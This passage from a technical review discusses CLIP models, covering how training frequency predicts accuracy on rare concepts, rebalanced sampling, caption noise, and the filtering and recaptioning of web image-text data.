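| CC12M | 48.3% | 51.2% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

With CC12M as the base, the benefit of adding other styles shrinks from 12.2 points to 2.9. Kempf and colleagues note that CC12M already contains many sketches and clip-art images, so the label "natural only" is no longer accurate. The larger number of photographs may also contribute to the drop, and this experiment can't separate the two causes. They suggest using LAION-Natural as the base for a much cleaner test at a larger scale, but they lacked the computing power to run it.

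With CC12M, the penalty for partial exposure disappears when the other styles are present but is still 6.6 points without them. Sketches on the web cover far more than 330 classes, so the shortcut probably harms a web-scale model less on common objects. The model might still favour "duck" over the name of a rare bird that people photograph but seldom draw.

Template captions could bias the results in either direction. They always name the right class, which real captions of sketches often don't, so they may make learning from drawings look too easy. But they also omit the backgrounds and secondary objects that good web captions mention. According to Xue and colleagues' theory, those details make a model more robust, so omitting them may make robustness look harder to achieve than it is with good web captions.

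The absolute accuracies are weak evidence about OpenAI's CLIP. In the same experiments, a small Vision Transformer scored only 5.9% on sketches when trained on natural images and 8.2% when the other styles were added. The added styles improved accuracy, as they did for ResNet-50, but the model was too weak to show how much a well-trained one would gain.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation may explain why CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches after the 2023 pruning of near matches. It probably contributes, but CLIP could still train on less similar sketches of the same classes, so it did not have to combine a familiar object with a familiar style. Many combinations are rare in web data rather than absent, and *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports that pre-training frequency predicts accuracy even on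 absent combinations.

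## How often a concept appears in the training data

Kempf and colleagues controlled whether a class appeared in a style at all, but in web data the more common problem is that a concept appears only rarely. LAION-400M contains huge numbers of dog pictures but very few of some bird species, and users may ask a CLIP model trained on it to recognise both. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how CLIP's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the training data. They concluded that steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more examples, and that CLIP does well on many "zero-shot" tests largely because its training data included the tested concepts.

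### Counting 4,029 concepts

The researchers took their concepts from 27 test datasets, using the class names from 17 classification tests and the nouns in the captions or prompts of two retrieval tests and eight image-generation tests. They then counted how often each concept appeared in five training sets: CC3M, CC12M, YFCC-15M, LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics. They used LAION-Aesthetics to study image generators.

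To search the captions, the researchers reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" counts as "dog", and built an index from words to captions. For a concept of several words, they looked up each word separately and kept the captions that contained all of them. This can produce false matches, such as "a black lab in a winter coat" for "lab coat".

The study searched the images with RAM++, a network that estimates the probability that each concept on a list appears in a picture. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each concept to help RAM++ recognize it. A concept counted as present if its probability was at least 0.7, a strict threshold that avoids most false matches but misses some true ones. The concept's frequency is the number of image-caption pairs in which it was found in both the image and the caption.

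### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues found a relation of the form

$$\text{accuracy}=a+b\,\log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

so accuracy rises by b percentage points each time the number of matching pairs grows tenfold. Take a hypothetical model with a = 20 and b = 10. It scores 30% on a concept with 10 pairs, 40% with 100, 50% with 1,000 and 60% with 10,000. Going from 30% to 40% takes 90 extra pairs, from 40% to 50% takes 900, and from 50% to 60% takes 9,000. Reaching 80% would take a million pairs in total. The line must flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

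All ten CLIP models in the study roughly followed this pattern, in both classification and retrieval. It also held for two CLIP variants with extra training objectives, and for counts based on captions alone or images alone. Lowering the tagger's threshold to 0.6 or 0.5 made the counts noisier, but the correlations remained positive and statistically significant. The table gives average classification accuracy by number of matching pairs for some of the models:

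| Training data and image encoder | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| CC12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

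Frequency grows about a thousandfold, or three tenfold steps, from the 1–10 column to the last one. The ViT-B/16 trained on CC12M gains 31.5 points over that range, about 10.5 per step, so a ten-point gain requires roughly nine times the data. The same encoder trained on LAION-400M gains only 6.2 points per step, so a ten-point gain requires about 40 times the data.

But the LAION model scores 52.1% on concepts with one to ten matching pairs, compared with 25.6% for the CC12M model. The two groups contain different concepts, but LAION's should be more obscure, because they have so few matches among 400 million pairs. Unless the counts miss far more pairs in LAION, the rest of the training data must also help the model recognise rare concepts. Frequency therefore predicts differences in accuracy between concepts within one training set better than it predicts a concept's accuracy across training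 sets.

The largest LAION model scores 60.4% on concepts with no matching pairs, slightly more than on those with one to ten. These concepts may well be in the data, because the strict threshold misses some pictures and the caption search misses other names for the same thing. Udandarao and colleagues left them out of their main plots for this reason, but the trend held when they included them. In CC3M, where accuracy on such concepts is much lower than on the rest, a count of zero probably does mean the concept is nearly absent.

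### Similar images and synthetic data

Common concepts are more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, and this alone could produce the trend. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed 50 million images highly similar to the test images from LAION-200M, using a similarity-pruning method from a 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. A model trained on the remaining 150 million images was substantially less accurate, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency.

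This control is incomplete. According to the paper's appendix, the pruning was based on similarity to ImageNet's test images, but the evaluation covered 17 classification and two retrieval datasets. Close matches to test images in the other datasets, such as those of birds or aircraft, may have survived the pruning.

Another control used SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. The trend appeared again, so it is unlikely to depend entirely on quirks of web pages, such as careless captions for obscure things. But Udandarao and colleagues also found that image generators often draw rare concepts incorrectly, so a model trained on generated pictures of an obscure bird may be learning from pictures of a different bird.

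### Are rare concepts simply harder?

A concept can be rare on the web because its name is very specific. People post far more pictures of "dogs" than of "Sussex spaniels", and telling a Sussex spaniel from other spaniels would be difficult even with plenty of examples. Neither control separates the effect of rarity from this difficulty.

For *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched the captions of YFCC-15M for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found fewer than ten matches for 29 of them. A CLIP model trained on YFCC was still at least 50% accurate on 12 of those 29. "Potter's wheel" and "curly-coated retriever" had one match each, but the model was 72% accurate on the potter's wheel and 6% accurate on the retriever. The ImageNet classes include dozens of other dogs that the model can confuse with the retriever, but little that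 looks like a potter's wheel.

Wen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between frequency and accuracy across all the ImageNet classes in publicly available CLIP models, and the correlation was even weaker with larger training sets. Udandarao and colleagues found a stronger relationship, but they pooled many datasets and averaged over the concepts at each frequency, which hides the variation between individual concepts. When Wen and colleagues averaged ImageNet classes in a similar way, accuracy was also lower for rare classes, with a wide spread. They found that accuracy depended more on frequency in datasets of birds, flowers and satellite images than in most others. If these specialised datasets contain many rare concepts and are hard for other reasons, pooling them with easier datasets would make the overall trend steeper.

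Class names can also distort the relation between concept frequency and accuracy. Udandarao and colleagues' paper lists one aircraft class as "707320", but a web caption would more likely use "Boeing 707". The odd name lowers the count and may also lower accuracy if the zero-shot classifier uses it. In that case, a better name might help more than extra pictures. Some very common concept names, such as "watch", "bear" and "park", have several meanings, which the researchers suspect is one reason accuracy dips at the highest frequencies in CC3M and CC12M.

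Changing the frequency of a class and retraining gives better evidence of cause than comparing different concepts. Wen and colleagues cut some classes in ImageNet-Captions to one training image, or to none, and CLIP models trained from scratch then failed on them. Kempf and colleagues' models improved as they trained on more sketches of the held-out classes. These experiments show that frequency has an effect, but they don't establish the logarithmic formula, which comes from comparing different concepts. If the rarer concepts are also harder, the formula overstates how much accuracy would improve with more examples of any one of them.

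### Why imbalance harms CLIP less than a supervised classifier

Wen and colleagues found that imbalanced data bias CLIP less than they bias a supervised classifier, and traced much of the difference to the training task. An ordinary ImageNet classifier is trained to choose among all 1,000 classes at every step, so each picture of a common class lowers the scores of all the rare ones. CLIP is trained to choose only among the captions in the current batch, so common classes lower the score of any given rare class less often. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers about 600 classes, and a batch of web data covers a much smaller share of the concepts mentioned in the full dataset's captions.

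In a test of this explanation, a supervised classifier chose among a random subset of the classes at each training step. Its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on template captions. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best. Among the CLIP models, more descriptive captions and larger training sets reduced the bias further.

The ideal solution to the contrastive loss points in the same direction. Write p(x|y) for the probability of image x among images of class y, and p(y) for the frequency of the class. Leaving out terms that are the same for every class, the ideal scores are

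$$\text{supervised: }\ \ln p(x\mid y)+\ln p(y)\qquad\qquad\text{CLIP: }\ \ln p(x\mid y)$$

Suppose a photograph of a white dog fits "kuvasz" twice as well as "golden retriever", but golden retrievers are 100 times as common in training. The ideal supervised classifier favours "golden retriever" by 50 to 1, which is sensible if the test data has the same imbalance, but not if both breeds are equally common. The ideal CLIP model favours "kuvasz" by 2 to 1. In this idealised case, rarity harms CLIP only by giving it few examples to learn what a kuvasz looks like.

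Knowledge from other data can partly make up for missing examples. Wen and colleagues cut some classes to one image or none. CLIP models did much better on these classes when they used a frozen text encoder from a fully trained CLIP model, which already represented how the class names relate to others. A supervised classifier reached a similar level only when it used the same text embeddings and also chose among random subsets of classes.

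### New combinations of familiar objects

If CLIP learns each object separately, it should handle two familiar objects that it has never seen together. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They used Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, two tests in which a model finds the image for a given caption or the caption for a given image. They used the same counting method to select test examples whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all in the same image-caption pair.

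For a test example with n objects, they predicted success from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

$$f_{\text{avg}}=\big(f_1\,f_2\cdots f_n\big)^{1/n}$$

Two objects with frequencies of 100 and 10,000 have a geometric mean of 1,000. Doubling either frequency raises the mean to about 1,414, but this takes 100 more pairs for the rare object and 10,000 for the common one. If the formula is right, collecting more examples of the rarer object improves accuracy on the combination with far less new data.

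The prediction worked for models with different encoders and training sets. The chance that the right answer was among the model's top ten rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the mean frequency, flattening only for the best models as they approached 100%. Models did about as well on unseen combinations as on seen ones when searching for images from captions, but slightly worse on unseen ones when searching for captions from images.

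This is encouraging evidence of compositional generalisation, but some of the "unseen" combinations probably did appear in training images, because the tagger misses objects and captions often leave out things in the background. An example with three objects also counts as unseen even if the model has seen every pair of them together. And a model may not need to recognise the whole combination to retrieve the right image. If only one picture in the collection shows a zebra, the model can match it to "a zebra beside an umbrella" without recognising the umbrella. The study covers only objects, so it doesn't show whether the frequencies of a class and a style predict accuracy in the same way.

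### Let It Wag!

More than two thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted appear almost negligibly often relative to the size of the datasets. Much the same concepts are rare in each dataset. The correlation between concept frequencies in two datasets ranges from 0.63, for CC3M and LAION-400M, to 0.97, for CC12M and YFCC-15M. Combining web datasets is therefore unlikely to fill many of the gaps.

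To test models on rare concepts, the researchers built Let It Wag!, a set of 130,000 web images in 290 classes, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Half of the classes have fewer than 100 matching pairs in LAION-400M. The researchers used only images from after January 2023, to limit overlap with the training data, and checked the labels by hand. They then evaluated 40 CLIP models, including these:

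| Training data | Image encoder | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data | ViT-B/16 | 68.34% | 37.85% | 30.49 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 67.02% | 39.13% | 27.89 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | ViT-B/16 | 70.80% | 46.50% | 24.30 |
| DataComp | ViT-B/16 | 73.48% | 52.89% | 20.59 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-B/16 | 76.24% | 56.59% | 19.65 |
| WebLI | SO400M | 83.44% | 67.32% | 16.12 |
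| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H/14 | 83.44% | 71.91% | 11.53 |

Every model did worse on the rare concepts in Let It Wag! than on ImageNet, even though Let It Wag! has fewer than a third as many classes. The paper's main text reports drops of up to 20 points, but its full results include several of more than 30. Rarity is probably not the only cause, since many of the classes are bird species, dog breeds or aircraft versions that are hard to tell apart. The test has no comparison group of common concepts that are equally hard to distinguish.

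Newer training sets and larger encoders have narrowed the gap considerably. Among the larger models, accuracy on Let It Wag! is about 1.58 points higher for each extra point on ImageNet. The training data also matter, since the last two models in the table have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by 4.6 points on rare concepts.

Strong encoders still have more trouble with these classes, but the scores are not enough to tell whether their accuracy follows the logarithmic formula. Checking this would require counting concepts in each model's training data, and some of those datasets, such as WebLI, are not public.

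### Rebalancing the training data

One way to help rare concepts is to train on fewer examples of common ones. MetaCLIP does this by limiting each entry in a long list of concepts to 20,000 image-caption pairs. In the table above, its ViT-B/16 beats the one trained on LAION-400M by 7.4 points on Let It Wag! but only 3.8 on ImageNet. This is consistent with balancing helping rare concepts, although the two training sets may differ in other ways.

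A more direct test comes from Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*. Their method, DynamiCS, groups training images into clusters of similar pictures, then takes fewer samples from large clusters and more from small ones. If cluster i contains $c_i$ images and the training run needs T samples per pass, the cluster supplies

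$$S_i=\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}\,T$$

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary random sampling, while α = 0 draws the same number of samples from every cluster. The researchers chose α = 0.2, which still draws more samples from larger clusters but greatly reduces the difference. Under ordinary random sampling, a cluster of a million images supplies 1,000 times as many samples as a cluster of 1,000, but with α = 0.2 it supplies only about four times as many.

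They compared this with random sampling on filtered DataComp data, using the same encoder and the same amount of training:

| Sampling method | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same subset on every pass | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Random, new subset on every pass | 66.2% | 36.2% |
| Rebalanced, same subset on every pass | 68.0% | 43.7% |
| Rebalanced, new subset on every pass (DynamiCS) | 69.2% | 46.5% |

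Rebalancing raised accuracy on rare concepts by 8.2 points with a fixed subset and by 10.3 points with a changing one. ImageNet accuracy also rose, by 3.5 and 3.0 points, so the improvement did not lower accuracy on more familiar classes. Because the image pool was the same, this is good evidence that the usual imbalance is itself part of the problem. It also shows that repeating scarce images can help, since the extra samples from small clusters are repeats of images already in them.

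In smaller training runs, making all clusters equal scored 19.5% on Let It Wag!, slightly below the 20.2% for α = 0.2. Random sampling scored 13.4%, and α = 2, which favours large clusters even more, scored 5.1%. The researchers chose α using these runs, which had the same two tests as the main comparison, so the reported gains may be slightly too high. But every setting they tried between 0 and 0.8 beat random sampling on both tests, so the benefit does not depend on the exact value.

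In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) choose the mix of concepts for each batch during training. They labelled the concepts in 128 million image-caption pairs from the web and built batches that either cover a wide range of concepts or favour images with many objects. They report strong results on tests of rare concepts.

Developers of multimodal language models have also adopted rebalancing. For *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an openly released model, the developers used MetaCLIP's encoders to match each image to its closest concepts, then favoured images with rare concepts when sampling a training set of 85 million images. This avoids relying on captions but depends on the encoder recognising rare concepts. If the encoder confuses a rare bird with a common one, the method counts pictures of the rare bird as the common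 one and is less likely to select them.

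## Caption errors and data filtering

A training pair can teach CLIP about a rare bird only if the caption relates to the bird in the picture. While counting concepts, Udandarao and colleagues also measured how often captions don't match their images. They compared the concepts that their image tagger found in each picture with those in its caption, and counted the pair as mismatched if they shared none. As a check, they judged whether the caption was relevant to the image in 200 random pairs from each of four datasets.

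| Dataset | Mismatched pairs | Automatic rate | Rate in the hand check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 0.56 million | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC12M | 2.1 million | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 5.4 million | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 23.1 million | 14.3% | – |
| LAION-400M | 22.0 million | 5.3% | 7.0% |

The two methods agree about as well as samples of 200 allow. YFCC-15M probably has the highest rate because nobody filtered its text for quality, and Flickr users often describe the occasion instead of what the picture shows.

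The automatic method can produce both false mismatches and false matches. It covers only 4,029 concepts, so it can count an accurate caption as a mismatch when the object is not on the list. A single shared concept is also enough for a match, so a picture of a kestrel on a fence passes even if its caption mentions only the fence.

LAION-400M's makers had already used OpenAI's CLIP to remove pairs with a low similarity between image and text, so the dataset's low rate doesn't show that captions on the web are usually accurate. They built the larger LAION-5B in the same way. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that it had 50 billion pairs before the CLIP filtering, about ten times the number in its name.

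### How a wrong caption spreads

If a shop's web page shows a drawing of a penguin beside the text "free delivery on all orders", training moves the drawing's embedding towards that phrase and away from any captions in the batch that mention penguins. The update changes weights that the encoder uses for every image, so the embeddings of similar drawings move a little too. Correctly captioned penguin drawings in other batches have the opposite effect, so one bad caption hardly matters if there are thousands of penguin drawings, but it might if there are only ten.

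Caption errors affect the embedding of the class name "penguin" more directly when the word itself appears beside the wrong picture. For example, captions of paperbacks from the publisher Penguin could move this embedding towards those of book covers. In a zero-shot classifier, an error in either embedding can reduce the margin by which the right name scores higher than the others.

People who fine-tune the image encoder usually discard the text encoder, which removes the errors in how it represents words. Errors in the image embeddings remain, and they limit the accuracy of a linear probe and give full fine-tuning a worse starting point.

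The error can also affect models that never trained on the original pair. Dataset makers often select pairs by CLIP score, the cosine similarity between an existing CLIP model's embeddings of an image and its caption. LAION-2B includes only pairs with English captions and scores above 0.28. If the scoring model handles penguin drawings badly, the accurate caption "penguin, pencil on paper" might score only 0.25. The filter then removes the pair, and the next model has fewer penguin drawings to learn from.

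### Adding noise on purpose

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023), Chen, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of wrong captions by changing the captions and keeping the images. They swapped captions between random pairs in YFCC-15M until 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the pairs had the wrong caption, then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder on each version. In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ViT-B/16 encoder and the combined pairs of YFCC-15M and CC12M.

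The formula for the ideal similarity gives an idea of what to expect. Write r for the ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)) in that formula. Swapping leaves the overall frequencies of images and captions unchanged. If a fraction η of the pairs receive a random caption, the ratio becomes

$$r_{\eta}=(1-\eta)\,r+\eta$$

Every ratio moves towards 1, the value for unrelated pairs, but their order stays the same. An ideal zero-shot classifier with equally common class names would therefore still give the same answers, with smaller margins. In the earlier invented example with dogs, cats and sketches, the margins between the right animal and the wrong one would be:

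| Swapped captions | Photograph of a dog | Sketch of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.18 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 2.73 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 1.59 | 0.13 |

Swapping 30% of captions cuts the margin by half for the photograph and by about two thirds for the sketch. In this example, random errors reduce the margin most for images whose captions were already unreliable.

Chen and colleagues' trained models did get worse at zero-shot classification of ImageNet:

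| Swapped captions | ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | ViT-B/16, YFCC-15M and CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.64% | 45.43% |
| 5% | 30.86% | 44.10% |
| 10% | 29.54% | 43.22% |
| 20% | 27.72% | 40.48% |
| 30% | 26.53% | 38.57% |

Even the models in the top row trained on noisy data. Udandarao and colleagues estimate that about 36% of YFCC-15M's captions are already irrelevant, so swapping another 5% at random would raise the rate to about 40%. The experiment measures the harm from these additional random errors. Natural errors are less random. A Flickr user who labels 200 pictures "Holiday 2009" makes the same omission 200 times, and the other captions can't cancel it out as they can a random swap.

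In linear probes on the same encoders, 5% or 10% noise in pre-training slightly improved average accuracy on 14 datasets where the probe's training and test images came from the same source. Higher noise levels reduced it. On images out-of-distribution for the probe's training data, accuracy fell with each increase in noise. These tests included probes trained on DomainNet's photographs or sketches and tested on its other styles, and probes trained on ImageNet and tested on six variants of it. Because low noise improved accuracy on one kind of test and reduced it on the other, a general weakening of the encoder can't explain the results.

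Chen and colleagues found the same pattern, with smaller differences, after full fine-tuning, which updates the encoder's weights. The effect was no longer prominent in ResNet-50, but ViT-B/16 still had a significant gap. Object detection was less sensitive to label noise. With a ResNet-50 pre-trained on noisy ImageNet labels instead of captions, a standard detector scored 38.5 on the COCO benchmark with no added noise, 38.6 with 5% or 10%, and 37.9 with 30%.

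### The spectrum of the embeddings and a proposed repair

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the frozen encoders' features. They put the features for a whole dataset into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how far the features extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Let $p_i$ be the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, with the largest first. They used two summaries:

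$$\text{SVE}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad \text{LSVR}=-\ln p_1$$

Singular value entropy (SVE) is high when the features use many directions. The largest singular value ratio (LSVR) is high when no direction dominates. For example, singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give an SVE of 1.09 and an LSVR of 0.51, while the flatter set 4, 2, 2 and 2 gives 1.33 and 0.92.

Caption noise flattened the singular value spectrum of the features. Chen and colleagues suggest that a few extra directions help a probe separate familiar classes, but that with more noise the encoder uses them to memorise wrong captions. They link the drop in accuracy on shifted tests to a decrease in the largest singular value, which they take to represent the most transferable part of the features. The evidence is a correlation across noise levels, and noise could affect the spectrum and the accuracy independently.

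One repair, NMTune, keeps the encoder frozen and trains a small network on top of it. It adds three terms to the usual classification loss. The first keeps the new features close to the old ones, the second discourages different coordinates from carrying the same information, and the third increases the largest singular value's share of the total. The method needs only the encoder's outputs, so it also works with models available only through an API.

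For a ViT-L CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, average accuracy on four shifted tests was 66.9% with a linear probe, 69.5% with the small network alone and 70.5% with the extra terms. For a ConvNeXt-L model, the figures were 66.9%, 68.4% and 70.3%. The extra terms therefore added about one point for the ViT-L model and two for the ConvNeXt-L model. It is hard to tell whether they undo damage from bad captions, because there is no clean version of LAION-2B to compare with. In the experiments with artificial noise, NMTune narrowed the gap between the original encoder and the one with 5% noise, but it improved both, so part of its benefit is unrelated to noise.

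### When higher accuracy goes with lower robustness

Effective robustness assumes that models with higher accuracy on standard test data usually have higher accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels can reverse this relation. The results are for supervised classifiers, so they apply to CLIP only by analogy.

In one experiment, more than 400 networks were trained to classify satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. Without label noise, networks that were more accurate on the standard test were also more accurate on the shifted one. With 50% label noise, and training continued until each network fitted every wrong label, this correlation became negative. It stayed positive, though weaker, for networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped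 early.

Their explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using details that have nothing to do with the class. These nuisance features do little harm while test images resemble the training images, but a shift can change many of them at once. For a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features, they prove a lower bound on the chance that a shift overturns a positive classification:

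$$P(\text{error})\ge 1-\exp\left(-\frac{k\,(ma-c/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

Here m and M are the smallest and largest weights on the nuisance features, a is how strongly the average shift acts against those weights, c is the largest score the classifier gives any image, and σ is the random spread of the shift. The bound holds only if c is at most mak. With m = M = 0.1, a = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 1, the chance of error is at least 12% for k = 25 nuisance features, 71% for 40 and over 99.9% for 100. Larger noisy datasets contain more wrong labels to memorise, and in Sanyal and colleagues' simulations they raised accuracy on standard test data but lowered it on shifted data.

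Chen and colleagues' probes show a similar pattern, with a small improvement on familiar tests and a loss on shifted ones. Their CLIP models, like OpenAI's, went through the data 32 times, which gave them some opportunity to memorise individual captions. But the researchers in these studies did not check how many wrong captions CLIP had memorised, and its standard and shifted accuracies usually rise together. Gaining on one while losing on the other is therefore better seen as a risk of heavy repetition on noisy data than as typical of CLIP models.

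### Filtering the web

The usual remedy for bad captions is to remove them. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) set up a competition to find better ways of filtering. They collected CommonPool, 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, and fixed the model, the training code and the number of training samples, so entrants could change only which pairs to train on. They also removed near-duplicates of the test images, about 3% of the images they downloaded. The table shows results for some of their own filters on a tenth of the pool. The last column is an average over six shifted test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

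| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 37.8% |
| English caption, minimum caption length and image size | 298 million | 51.6% | 42.3% |
| English caption with a word from an ImageNet class name | 317 million | 56.1% | 46.5% |
| Image similar to ImageNet's | 293 million | 57.2% | 45.4% |
| Highest 30% of CLIP scores | 384 million | 57.8% | 47.4% |
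| Image similar to ImageNet's and high CLIP score | 140 million | 63.1% | 50.8% |

Training on the smaller sets meant repeating each pair more often, but repetition doesn't explain the gains, because random subsets of the pool were no better than the whole pool, and small ones were much worse. Keeping about 30% of the pairs by CLIP score worked best, and a very strict threshold was harmful.

On the full pool, with a larger encoder, the combined filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2% and accuracy under distribution shift from 61.2% to 67.9%. These gains are smaller than the 17.2 and 13.0 points on the tenth of the pool, perhaps because bad pairs do less harm to a large model with enough data. The resulting dataset, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs.

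Choosing images for their similarity to ImageNet seems to improve ImageNet accuracy more than robustness. The filter based on caption words scores 1.1 points lower than the image filter on ImageNet but 1.1 points higher on the shifted tests. At the next smaller scale, the caption filter again scores lower on ImageNet (25.5% versus 26.8%) and slightly higher on the shifted tests (21.5% versus 21.3%). ImageNet contains few drawings, so images that resemble it are probably less likely to be drawings, though Gadre and colleagues did not count them.

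The image filter may have helped more with rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues list a ViT-L/14 trained on CommonPool that is probably Gadre and colleagues' full-scale model with only the CLIP-score filter, since both score 76.4% on ImageNet. It scores 47.0% on the rare concepts of Let It Wag!, while the DataComp-1B model scores 63.0%. That would be a gain of 16 points from the image filter, compared with less than 3 on ImageNet. Many classes in both tests are animals, which could explain why images similar to ImageNet's were so useful.

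### Filters that learn what to keep

A CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how well it filters training data. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, found that a model with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's could select equally good training data. The data used to train the filter mattered more. They trained filters on 10 million pairs from CC12M and gradually replaced these with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined steadily as the unfiltered share grew, but even a small share was enough to make the data they selected only slightly better than unfiltered data.

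A CLIP model trained on noisy pairs may still classify images reasonably well, yet be nearly useless for telling good captions from bad ones. This matters for how caption errors spread from one dataset to the next. One reason could be that classification only requires ranking a few class names correctly, while filtering requires comparing scores across all kinds of images and captions.

Fang and colleagues built their best filter by starting from OpenAI's weights, training on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, and then fine-tuning on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photographs. They applied it to CommonPool and kept the top 15%. A ViT-L/14 trained on the resulting dataset, DFN-2B, reached 81.4% on ImageNet and 68.8% on the shifted tests, 2.2 and 0.9 points above DataComp-1B. In a comparison on a tenth of the pool, fine-tuning the filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points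 and shifted accuracy by 3.2, but the average over all 38 tests by only 1.0, so much of the benefit was specific to data like the fine-tuning sets.

Using ImageNet to choose web data was better for robustness than adding ImageNet to the training set. Adding it raised accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but not on ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R. Using a filter fine-tuned on ImageNet raised accuracy on all five. The filter selects from a varied pool, so it can find images that resemble ImageNet's in content without being copies of them.

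*Filter Like You Test* (2025) reports 40.1% accuracy on ImageNet at the scale of 128 million pairs, compared with 37.1% for DFN-2B's filter. It combines a learned filter with a sampling method that controls how often each pair repeats. But the filter used ImageNet's training set as its target, so its ImageNet accuracy is weak evidence that it helps with unfamiliar images.

### Better captions or better images?

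Filtering removes pictures along with their captions, so when a filter improves a model, the gain may come from removing bad captions, bad pictures, or both. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, which changed only the captions, swapping 30% of them lowered ImageNet accuracy by 6 to 7 points.

Fang and colleagues' comparison of filter types gives a rough idea of their importance. Some filters used only the image to classify it as coming from a chosen dataset or from the raw web. The others in the table compared the image with its caption.

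| Filter and its training data | ImageNet | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Image only, CC12M | 20.3–21.8% | 25.7–27.6% |
| Image only, ImageNet | 24.2–26.6% | 29.2–29.5% |
| Image and caption (CLIP), CC12M | 28.9% | 33.5% |

Filtering by image alone produced up to 9.0 of the 11.3 points gained on ImageNet, but only when the filter selected images similar to ImageNet's. With CC12M as the training data, comparing images with their captions worked far better than using images alone, and it also gave the best average across all the tests. Accurate captions therefore seem to matter for general performance, though much of the gain on a particular test can come from selecting suitable images. The comparison is imperfect because an image-only filter may also favor websites that write better captions.

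Another result suggests that captions need not be perfect once the data is well filtered. Fang and colleagues added their 357 million human-verified pairs to DFN-2B and retrained the ViT-L/14. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.4% to 81.3%, while accuracy under distribution shift rose from 68.8% to 69.1%. The verified pairs had already influenced which data the filter selected, which may be why training on them directly added so little.

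### Rewriting captions

A captioning model can write a new caption for a badly captioned picture so that the picture doesn't have to be discarded, which is especially valuable if it shows something rare. Recaptioning also allows an experiment in which only the text changes. Gadre et al. and Udandarao et al. both suggest machine-written captions for future work, but neither group tested them.

Fewer mismatches would not guarantee a better encoder. Suppose a captioning model describes every kuvasz and every Samoyed, another white breed, as "a white dog". All the captions are correct, so the mismatch rate is zero, but they give the encoder no signal for telling the two breeds apart. Web captions that name the breed only one time in ten would provide some signal, even if the rest were useless.

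Xue et al. and Wen et al. also found benefits from more descriptive captions. A captioning model could therefore help if it adds backgrounds and secondary objects, but could do harm if it replaces specific names with general ones. Keeping the original caption as an alternative would preserve names the model doesn't know, but also some of the original errors.

For drawings, the result would depend on whether the captioning model recognises what they depict. If it writes "a pencil drawing of an animal" for both penguins and puffins, it leaves out which animal is shown, the same omission that made the web captions unhelpful.

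### What filters leave out

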